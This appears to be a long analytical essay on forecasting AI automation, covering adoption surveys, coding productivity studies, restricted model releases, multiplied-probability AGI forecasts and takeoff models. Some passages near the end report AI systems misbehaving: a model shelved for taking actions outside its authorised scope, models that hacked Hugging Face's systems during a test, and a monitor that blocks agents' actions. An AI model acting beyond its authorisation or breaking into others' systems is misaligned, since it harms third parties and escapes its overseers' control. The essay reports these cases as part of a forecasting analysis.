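Liability could be a harder limit. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models score 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could cause. They cap automation at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 where a failure could bring serious litigation, and at zero where it could injure or kill. These caps are assumptions, so the finding that dangerous work resists automation follows largely from the formula. The paper's comparison with a panel of 31 experts is more informative. On activities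 where the models disagreed about the risk, the managers and lawyers on the panel gave an average risk score of 2.86 out of 5, against the models' 2.51. People who might have to answer for a failure are more cautious, but their caution doesn't always prevent deployment, since driverless taxis carry passengers every day even though they can kill.

### Electric motors and driverless taxis

The usual historical comparison is with electric motors. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The motors' share took about two more decades to pass half.

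In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Builders stacked several floors around the engine, and machines stood where the shafts could reach them. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work needed it, usually in a single-storey building. That meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

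Desk work has no shafts or belts, so a firm can replace its software much faster than its buildings. The closest equivalent to the shafts is the way a firm divides up work and approvals. If an insurer's AI settles claims in a minute but a manager approves payments only on Fridays, customers may still wait days for their money. Unlike a motor, AI may be able to help redesign the workplace around it, which could matter a great deal.

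Driverless taxis are a recent case that involves both software and machines. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

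That is still tiny compared with the market. Uber reported 3.5 billion rides and deliveries in the third quarter of 2025, almost 700 times Waymo's rate. Waymo had around 3,000 cars, so each made about 19 trips a day. At that rate, matching Uber would take about two million cars. Better software could increase the number of trips per car and the number of cities where the cars work, but it can't supply the cars alone.

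The slow rollout since 2015 was partly due to unfinished engineering, not just slow diffusion. For much of that time, the cars couldn't handle enough unusual situations to work without close support. Trust and regulation also affected the rollout. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service about a year later.

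### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. When it began asking in September 2023, it asked only about use in "producing goods or services", and 3.7% said yes. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

The U.S. Census Bureau then changed its survey question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. From 17 November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. The national share of businesses reporting AI use jumped to about 18%. The new wording therefore added some eight percentage points, about twice the growth over the next eight months.

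Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census figures, puts AI use at 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 21.8% for those to 26 July 2026 and 24.6% for those to 4 October. The Bureau changed its question again from 19 October because an executive order had told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The new question asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share who didn't know whether they used it then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused either change. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%.

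These percentages count a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share for the winter of 2025–26 at 18% of firms, but 32% when weighted by employment. Surveys of workers give a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

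The same pattern holds across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2025, 20.3% of all firms there and 52.1% of large ones used AI, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

In the last Census Bureau survey before the Bureau changed its term for AI, 27.6% of health and social care businesses said they had used AI, three percentage points above the national rate. The survey counts a clinic that uses AI to type up notes the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients, so adoption in diagnosis could still be very slow.

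Several surveys have tried to measure how deeply firms use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The payments company Ramp tracks what more than 85,000 American firms spend, and Inc. Russia published its October figures. McKinsey asked large companies about AI agents for *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August.

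| Who reported | Broad use | Deeper use or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% of firms use AI | Executives use it 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten report no effect on jobs or productivity |
| Small businesses (Goldman Sachs) | 86% use AI | 15% have fully integrated it into core operations |
| Ramp's customers | 56.8% pay for AI | The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month |
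| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue (McKinsey) | 40% are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier | The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37% |

None of these samples represents all firms. Owners who signed up for a business course are probably keener than most, and Ramp's customers already prefer digital tools. Yet all four surveys found that using AI at all was far more common than using it deeply. The average executive's 1.5 hours a week with AI is less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

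### Fitting a curve to two surveys

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only reluctant adopters remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the odds of use (the share of firms using the technology divided by the share not using it) grow at a constant rate.

The Census figures round to 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026. The odds of use therefore rose from 0.220 (18 ÷ 82) to 0.282 (22 ÷ 78), an increase of 28.5% in eight months, or about 46% a year. At 80% use, the odds are 4, about 14 times the July figure. At that growth rate, the odds take seven years to grow 14-fold, so the curve reaches 80% in the summer of 2033.

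That date is very sensitive to which surveys go into the calculation:

| Surveys used | Growth in the odds per year | Date when the curve reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 and July 2026, rounded (18%, 22%) | 46% | Mid-2033 |
| The same surveys, unrounded (17.3%, 21.8%) | 52% | Late 2032 |
| November 2025 and October 2026 (17.3%, 24.6%) | 66% | Autumn 2031 |
| November 2025 and early February 2026 (17.3%, 17.5%) | 6% | 2074 |

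A logistic curve can be drawn exactly through any two points, so the fit isn't evidence that adoption follows one. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If a third of firms never do, the share will never reach 80%. The OECD's own projection is slower, with about 45% of firms in its member countries using AI by 2030, according to Kommersant. The rounded fit gives 56% of American firms by July 2030.

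According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, the Bureau also draws a new sample each year, and it stopped collecting data from the old one on 26 July 2026. The two rounded points therefore come from different groups of firms, but this probably made little difference, as the estimate moved only from 21.5% to 21.8% when the new group came in.

For the next six months, firms' own plans may be a better guide than an adoption curve. A U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis study, summarised by TechInformed, compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

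Even a perfect forecast of the Census figure would reveal little about how much work AI has replaced. A firm counts as one user whether one person asked a chatbot for a slogan last week or AI has automated a whole department. The figure could therefore reach 80% with almost no work replaced, or stay at 40% while AI took over most of the work in large firms. Tabarrok reports that when the Bureau asked separately about jobs between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment in the last six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. These are also shares of firms and don't measure how many jobs were gained or lost, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh many small firms' hiring.

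### Why more code brought few extra releases

AI adoption in software is both broad and deep. *Who is using AI to code* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written code to estimate that AI writes 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched users of AI tools with similar non-users.

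AI autocomplete tools increased how often developers saved code changes by 40%. The increase was 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute this to the human work that surrounds coding, such as deciding what to build and reviewing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, so extra AI can hardly make up for missing human work. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

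A standard formula from economics shows how strong this limit is. Suppose that releases depend on coding and on all the other work, and that both start at 1:

releases = (0.57 × coding⁻³ + 0.43 × other work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, and the weights are chosen so that 2.8 times as much coding gives 1.3 times as many releases. With unlimited coding and no change in the other work, releases would rise by only about a third. If people did the other work 50% faster, 2.8 times as much coding would raise releases by 87%. The formula simplifies by lumping reviewing, testing and product decisions together. Still, on these numbers, a model would have to help with reviewing and testing as well as coding to raise releases much further.

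### Slow institutions or missing ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because it can go no faster than people, firms and institutions can change. They cite an early survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

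The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for abilities the models lack. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), he argued that an AI equal to a human worker would be easier to bring in than a new employee, since it could read all of a firm's documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. He added that firms already hire people they can't judge well in advance. Employers pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks AI companies earn so much less because their models can't do what those workers do. He considers learning on the job the most important missing ability.

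Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds a view between these two. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he said that AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies but not instantly. He took Anthropic's revenue growth, about tenfold a year for three years, as a sign of speed. But he said large companies adopt the same tools months later than start-ups because their lawyers and security teams have to approve them. Amodei's company sells these tools, but his account of approvals is easy to check and fits the insurer's case.

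The main question is whether a system as good as a person would still have to go through all six steps. Patel is right that a firm can put a new employee into an existing post without redesigning anything, but that post already comes with rules about who is responsible for the employee's mistakes. Most professions have no such rules yet for AI workers. His argument is therefore strongest for ordinary desk jobs, where mistakes do little harm, and weakest for medicine and law. It also covers only the savings from filling existing posts with AI. The factories David describes gained most from redesign, which a perfect substitute for a worker would not produce by itself.

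### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The gap in AI spending between firms in Ramp's data could reflect slow diffusion, or it could reflect how much better AI is at code than at other work. The top 1% of firms by AI spending pay a median of $10,200 per employee a month, over 600 times the overall median. Every firm can buy the same models, and the top firms wouldn't pay so much if the models were useless, so other firms may just be slow to adopt them. But many of the top firms are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups, and software engineering accounted for 72% of the spending whose purpose Ramp could identify.

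A fairer comparison would be between firms in the same line of work. If two similar law firms have the same models and one gets far more work out of them, the difference is due to diffusion. If both have tried hard and neither can hand over whole tasks, the models lack an ability those tasks require. Epoch AI's unsuccessful trial of six models on its own work was a test of this kind, since its staff know the technology well and had good reason to make it succeed.

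Krass describes a broader test that also suggests models lack some of the ability needed. Researchers at MIT gave text-based work tasks to 40 language models and asked people with experience of the jobs to rate the results. Depending on the type of job, between 47% and 73% of the results were minimally sufficient without edits. The best current models would probably do better, since the 40 included weaker ones. Still, employers have a good reason to wait if their staff would have to redo a quarter to a half of the work. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most such tasks by 2029.

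Customer support, by contrast, shows how fast firms can adopt AI when the models are good enough. According to Ramp, customer support's share of AI spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Lower spending on engineering after a summer peak explains part of that rise, but not most of it. Growth this fast makes it unlikely that adoption will take decades, at least for software that replaces a call or an email.

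Researchers could also track the use of a single model over time, since its ability stays fixed. If use of an old model for the same tasks keeps growing long after its release, firms are still working through the steps of deployment. If use mostly jumps when a better model appears, ability was the limit. Developers make this hard to observe by retiring old models and pushing customers to new ones.

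Uptake can also be a misleading sign of ability. METR (2026) reported that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in a trial in early 2025, when such tools were already popular. It began a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR judged the new data unreliable. Those who declined were probably the developers AI helped most, so the trial likely understates the gain. Once a tool is widely used, researchers struggle to find a comparison group.

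On this evidence, the models' ability is probably the main limit on AI use in most desk work today, while in software the main limit is the human work around the models. If models became reliable enough to work unsupervised, they could be widely used within a few years in desk jobs where mistakes do little harm. Wide use would take longer in medicine, transport and other fields that need new machines or laws.

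### Models that developers hold back

Developers can also delay wide use by restricting access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In May, METR estimated that the model could complete half of software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. One of the strongest measurements of AI ability that year therefore came from a system that most firms couldn't buy.

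With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted one set of functions instead of the whole model. On 1 September 2026, it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability under its own safety rules, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It began the rollout two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. A forecaster could therefore date the release of most of Astra's abilities to September 2026, but could not yet date the general release of its full cyber functions.

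Better AI doesn't shorten the lag caused by restricting an ability, and may lengthen it, since more capable models can do more harm. Competition limits the lag, because a restriction keeps an ability out of use only until another developer sells it. If all the leading developers hold back, or a law requires them to, the lag could last for years. A forecast that counts the time to wide use from the day a laboratory announces a result will then be too early by the length of the restriction.

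OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September 2026. This was a safety decision, but the same problem would have worried an ordinary employer. An insurer can't let a system make payments unsupervised if it sometimes takes unauthorised actions, however good it is at settling claims.

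## Combining the conditions in one forecast

An insurer can't automate its claims until a system is good enough, cheap enough and trusted, and a forecaster may estimate each condition separately. To combine such estimates into one forecast, forecasters commonly either pick a year and multiply the chances of everything that has to happen by then, or start from the year when they expect AI to surpass people at thinking work and add the delays that follow.

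### Multiplying the chances

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a contest entry posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten estimates.

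| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
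| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The two software steps leave a 24% chance, which is not especially pessimistic for a forecast made in 2023. The steps for cost, robots and chips then divide that chance by about 23, with cost alone accounting for a factor of more than six. The five possible derailments together divide it by less than three. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had skipped cost, robots and chips and kept their other numbers, their forecast would have been 9% instead of 0.4%. Their pessimism therefore comes mostly from the steps for cost, robots and chips, and much less from the software steps.

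### Where the 16% came from

The forecast estimates the cost of inference by using the human brain as a guide to how much computing an AGI would need. The longest criticism on the forum came from a commenter whom Sanders addresses as Paul. On Paul's reading, the estimate allows one to ten million arithmetic operations each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so if each one passes a signal about once a second, matching the brain would take 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.

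Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the paper was written, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one AGI would need between 100,000 and a million of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the AGI would cost $200,000 to $2 million an hour. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 8,000 to 80,000 to reach $25. According to the paper, hardware and software together must improve by a similar amount, at least five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000).

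Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected hardware to improve slowly, and the forecast is very sensitive to that. If computing power per dollar doubles every five years, chips contribute a factor of 16 over 20 years, and better software has to supply the remaining factor of 500 to 5,000. If it instead grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the rate Epoch AI reports, chips contribute a factor of about 3,300, and software has to supply only a factor of 2 to 24. That is well within past software gains. Paul wrote that thousandfold improvements over 20 years seem common in software.

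The estimate of the brain's computing power matters even more. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. A single H100 can supply that for $2 an hour. If he is right, the hardware was already cheap enough in 2023 and only the software was missing.

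Paul argued that existing machines contradict the higher estimate. It implies that copying the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computing than anybody had ever used, yet computers already matched people on a range of visual tasks. He also pointed out that Boston Dynamics' conventional control software, using about one operation per synapse, seemed to move its robots more competently than small animals move.

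Sanders, who worked at OpenAI as a research engineer, replied on the forum that Paul had misread them. He and Allyn-Feuer did not think that AI has to simulate neurons precisely, and they expected AI to beat the brain at more and more tasks. But they expected the earliest AGIs to be "expensive and uneven", as the first versions of most technologies are. This is a fair answer to the charge that they thought brains unbeatable, but it doesn't explain why anyone should start from the cost of a neuron if AI doesn't have to work like one. Paul also asked whether their cost estimate was really for the most demanding profession.

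The price falls measured since 2023 mostly count against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 16% estimate, and running a coding agent doesn't take 100,000 H100s. But their estimate covers nearly all jobs, and it could still prove right if the hardest remaining jobs need vastly more computing than the ones AI does now. That looks unlikely for desk work.

Correcting the cost step alone leaves the forecast low. Raising its probability from 16% to 80% increases the final product from 0.4% to 2%, and also raising the probability of fast learning from 40% to 80% brings it to 4%. A reader who thinks the true chance is 30% or more has to raise most of the other probabilities too, or reject the method.

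### Whether ten steps are too many

If ten steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only 11%. To get even odds, a forecaster has to give the steps an average of 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". Critics warn of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster splits an event into so many stages that modest doubts about each make the whole look nearly impossible.

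They thought their chain of probabilities was fair as long as it did not ignore other routes to the same result and each probability assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. They argued that it allowed for other routes because its steps are generic. The steps don't specify how the algorithms work, for example, and the only strong technical claim is that AGI will run on transistors made in very expensive factories.

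Another reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied, and that cheap inference and a huge expansion of chip production obviously go together. The objection is wrong as stated, because the probabilities of correlated events can be multiplied if each one is conditional on the earlier events. If two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together, the chance of the second given the first is 100%, and multiplying 50% by 100% gives the correct 50% chance of both. The authors agreed about the correlation and replied that they had allowed for it. If they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded, they would have put the chance of the chip expansion far below 46%.

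They also assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would face a higher risk of disruption from war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk from natural pandemics.

It is harder to say whether they adjusted enough. By the fifth step, the forecaster has to imagine a world where software can learn nearly every job faster than a person and do it for under $25 an hour, and where cheap robots exist. Companies in that world could make enormous profits from every extra chip. A 54% chance that they fail to expand production enough by 2043 is defensible only if the earlier steps succeed so late that too little time remains to do it. The authors do seem to have had late success in mind.

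Paul's main objection applies even if every conditional probability is right. He compared the chain of conditions to five random quantities that add up to a total. The total has a 50% chance of being above its average, but there is only a 3% chance that all five quantities are above theirs. Anyone who requires all five to be above average will badly underestimate the chance of an above-average total.

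Suppose the price of an AGI has to fall 10,000-fold, and a forecaster requires a hundredfold gain from chips and another from software. If software improves a thousandfold and chips only tenfold, the price falls far enough, but the forecast counts a failure because chips missed their target. Making one probability conditional on the other doesn't fix this unless the forecaster also lowers the target for chips when software beats its own.

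Paul wrote that the quality of robot a forecast requires "depends completely on the quality of your AI". He thought a very powerful AI could make do with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need far better ones. At a level in between, humanoids that cost millions of dollars each might be good enough.

Sanders disagreed because he thought existing robot bodies couldn't do most human jobs even with human-level AGI in control, and he had good evidence. Many people around the world would happily steer robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet almost nobody hires them to do it. If robots lacked only intelligence, employers could already have hired people to supply it cheaply. The argument has weakened a little since 2023, because companies now pay people to steer robots. But few pay people to do ordinary jobs that way, so robot bodies, or the controls that connect people to them, are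 probably still a limit. Paul replied that by "powerful" he had meant AI well above the human level, so they disagreed less than it first appeared.

### Wars, and other reasons for delay

The last five steps in the chain differ in kind from the earlier ones. Paul said he couldn't tell what the 70% for war was a probability of. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would slow AI down without making AGI impossible. He suggested that the 70% only corrects for one consideration that makes AGI later, and that a balanced list would include considerations that make it earlier.

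Sanders answered that the 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043. The estimate includes only severe wars and assumes that many of those would cause no such delay. He added that the risk looks high because the paper's other estimates put AGI, if it comes at all, near the end of the period. A five-year delay would push AGI past 2043 if it were due in 2040, but not if it were due in 2030.

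This is a sensible answer, and it means that nobody can correct one number alone. If inference becomes cheap by 2028 instead of 2040, there is more time to recover from a war, so the 70% should rise along with the 16%. The same goes for regulation, depressions and the building of chip factories. Raising only the 16%, to 80%, as in the calculation above, therefore gives too low a figure. Setting all five derailment steps to 100% as well gives about 5%, or just under 11% if the fast-learning step is also raised to 80%.

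### AI that speeds up its own later steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance to AGIs learning faster than people. They thought that some learning has to happen one attempt after another, because a system must see the consequences of its earlier actions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell at once who has won. Simulations of roads are imperfect, and feedback about crashes is slow and expensive, so self-driving car companies had to send out fleets and pay people to supervise them. Sanders wrote that if nobody invents AGI until 2038, about four years are left to train it for nearly every job.

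Paul thought that running thousands of copies at once would solve most of this. He guessed that a system might need about 10,000 rounds of practice in sequence, with a huge number of copies practising in each round, which would take about 14 months at an hour per round. He noted that people learn most physical skills within ten years, and new ones such as driving within tens of hours, so an AI that learned only as well as a person would have time to learn these skills before 2043.

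His larger point was that AI could become good at software and chip research first, because that work doesn't need a body, and then speed up the work on everything else, including robots. Sanders accepted that this was possible. He couldn't picture an AI becoming the world's best swimming teacher by practising on children in parallel, but thought one could first become excellent at AI research and later learn to teach swimming without any child drowning.

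Sanders concluded that his biggest disagreement with Paul was over the rate at which AI improves itself, and Paul agreed. If the rate is high, the conditional chances in the table are too low, since the first success makes all the others much easier. The steps also no longer describe the world well, because the later ones might be finished in quick succession.

Part of the disagreement was also about how strictly to define AGI. Paul said he didn't often think about AGI by such a strict definition, and cared more about AI's total effect on the economy. Sanders said they would have given higher odds under a looser definition, such as AI that raises world output by more than 100%. So a reader can accept their 0.4% estimate and still expect AI to transform the economy before 2043.

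### Adding delays to a date

The other method gives a year instead of a probability. In an invented example, a forecaster expects cognitive superiority in 2030. From then, she expects running costs to take two years to fall below wages, robots to take six years to become capable, and adoption to take five.

If all three delays run in parallel, the longest one determines the date, and all four conditions hold in 2036. If each delay starts only when the previous one ends, they total 13 years and the date is 2043. The forecaster's estimates are the same in both cases, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from whether the delays overlap.

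| How the delays run | Date with the delays as given | Date if AI halves each delay |
|---|---|---|
| All three in parallel | 2036 | 2033 |
| Cost and robots in parallel, then adoption | 2041 | Mid-2035 |
| One after another | 2043 | Mid-2036 |

Work on running costs and work on robots can largely happen at the same time, because inference prices fall regardless of progress in robotics and different engineers work on each. The price of the robots themselves is an exception. It falls mainly once factories produce them in quantity, which won't happen until the robots work.

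The delays from high running costs and slow adoption overlap only in part. A bank can connect an expensive system to its files and try it on its most valuable work, so the bank is ready when the price drops. But most small firms won't reorganise around a system they can't afford.

The delays from robotics and adoption overlap least. A hospital can't run a trial of a robot nurse until one exists, for example, though lawmakers could settle some questions of liability early. The robotics delay doesn't affect office work, so the forecaster's date for wide use in offices is 2035 if the cost and adoption delays overlap fully, and 2037 if they don't overlap at all.

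Assuming that AI halves every delay is also too simple. Better AI could speed up the design of a robot hand, but it can't make a court rule faster. If AI halves the delays for cost and robots but leaves adoption at five years, the parallel date is 2035 and the serial date is 2039. Adoption then replaces robots as the longest delay, so further progress in robotics wouldn't bring the parallel date forward.

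A less obvious weakness of adding delays is that it treats them as fixed. Suppose cognitive superiority comes in 2034 instead of 2030. If engineers would have finished a good robot body by 2036 anyway, the wait for robots shrinks from six years to two, and the final date hardly moves. If robots need a better model to control them, the six years start in 2034 and end in 2040. Cotra and Lee's argument about whether brains or bodies hold robots back therefore affects how much a change in one forecast should change the other.

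When delays run in parallel, a forecaster who uses only the middle estimate of each will usually get a date that is too early. Suppose robots have a 50% chance of being ready by 2036, and adoption has a 60% chance of being complete by then. If the two are independent, the chance that both are done is 30%, so the middle estimate for the pair is later than 2036. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied probabilities in the same way. Multiplying probabilities and adding delays give consistent results if a forecaster gives each delay a full range of probabilities and says how the delays depend on one another. In practice people rarely do this, so multiplied probabilities tend to be too low, and dates based on added delays can be too early or too late, depending on how the delays overlap.

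### When partial automation speeds up the rest

Both methods treat AI's help with its own progress as secondary. Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, made it central to his model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He called this period takeoff.

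The model's central variable is effective compute, the amount of computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. As AI becomes more valuable, companies spend more on chips and training, and AI also does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Both make effective compute grow faster, so AI can do still more of the research. The main difference from the worked example, where machines start to help in 2030, is that this model has no single starting date for that help.

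A toy version (much simpler than Davidson's equations) shows how strong the effect can be. If researchers need a year of work to automate each further tenth of all tasks, going from 20% to 100% takes eight years without help from AI. If AI does its share of the research instantly and for free, and people put all their time into the rest, the step from 20% takes only 0.8 years because people have 80% of the work left. The step from 50% takes half a year, and the step from 90% takes about five weeks. The eight steps add up to 3.6 years.

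If half of each step is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, the total is 5.8 years. The total therefore depends heavily on how much the remaining human work and scarce chips delay everything else. In the GitHub study, far more code led to only slightly more releases, which suggests that this effect can be large.

Davidson gave roughly even odds that takeoff would last less than three years. His central guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times more effective compute in training than one able to do 20% of them. Effective compute has to grow about 21-fold a year to cross that gap in three years. At that rate, a millionfold gap would take four and a half years. Nobody has measured the gap, because that would require both systems, so a sceptic should question this assumption first.

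His definition of AGI includes affordability and a short allowance for integration as well as cognitive superiority. An AI can "readily" do a task, in his sense, if a firm could get it working with less than a year of engineering and reorganising, and if using it would be profitable. The definition doesn't require any firm to have adopted the AI, and it excludes regulatory delays, even if approval takes four years.

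Davidson's forecast also leaves out physical work. In the worked example, his AGI would arrive in about 2032, when AI can think well enough and its running costs have fallen, but the robots would still be four years away. A short takeoff in his sense could shorten that wait, since the same AI could work on robot design, but his three-year estimate doesn't include the time to build the robots.

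## Which effects need robots, low cost and wide use

How much a lack of robots matters depends on the effect being forecast. AI could steal a bank's data without robots, but a boom in house building would need many robots or many builders. People often attach four effects to a single AGI date: a severe attack or accident, much faster AI research, much faster economic growth, and AI that could survive without people. Each needs a different mix of the four conditions, so one could arrive decades before another.

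### A single severe harm

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI system doesn't need robots to carry one out. The system doesn't have to be in wide use either, because one copy controlled by an attacker may be enough. It also doesn't have to be AGI, since a system that was bad at law and accounting would still be dangerous if it could break into networks better than skilled people can.

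Cost matters less to an attacker than to an employer, because an attacker compares it with what they could steal or destroy rather than with a wage. At $1,000 an hour, the system Newman imagined would cost $200,000 to run for 200 hours. No firm would pay that for five weeks of bookkeeping, but a criminal gang might if it expected to steal $10 million.

Failures also matter less to an attacker, so a system too unreliable to do a job may still be dangerous. An insurer has to find and fix every claim that the system gets wrong, while an attacker who needs only one success can ignore the failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders may notice the early ones and some targets may be beyond the system's abilities.

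Some severe harms need physical work, such as building a weapon, but the people who want to cause them can do that work themselves.

A model can also cause harm before it goes on sale. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

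AI developers already use AI on a large scale themselves. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions from that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Most of those may have been harmless, but a single company can clearly give its models many chances to go wrong.

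For severe harms, the important date is when a system first has the dangerous ability, so developers and some government institutes measure such abilities before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Restricting the release postpones only the risk from outside users.

### Faster AI research

AI research takes a much wider range of skills than a single attack, and one lucky success isn't enough. But researchers do it almost entirely on computers, at a few companies that can afford very high running costs. These companies can also use a model the day it finishes training, without most of the steps an insurer would have to take before using it.

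In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay wide use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability exists. She points out that the industry is lightly regulated and likes new technology. If chipmakers or other suppliers are slow to automate, AI companies can try to take over that work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed public figures on AI research. Anthropic rated its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

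Raj reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To reach AL5, Claude would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement.

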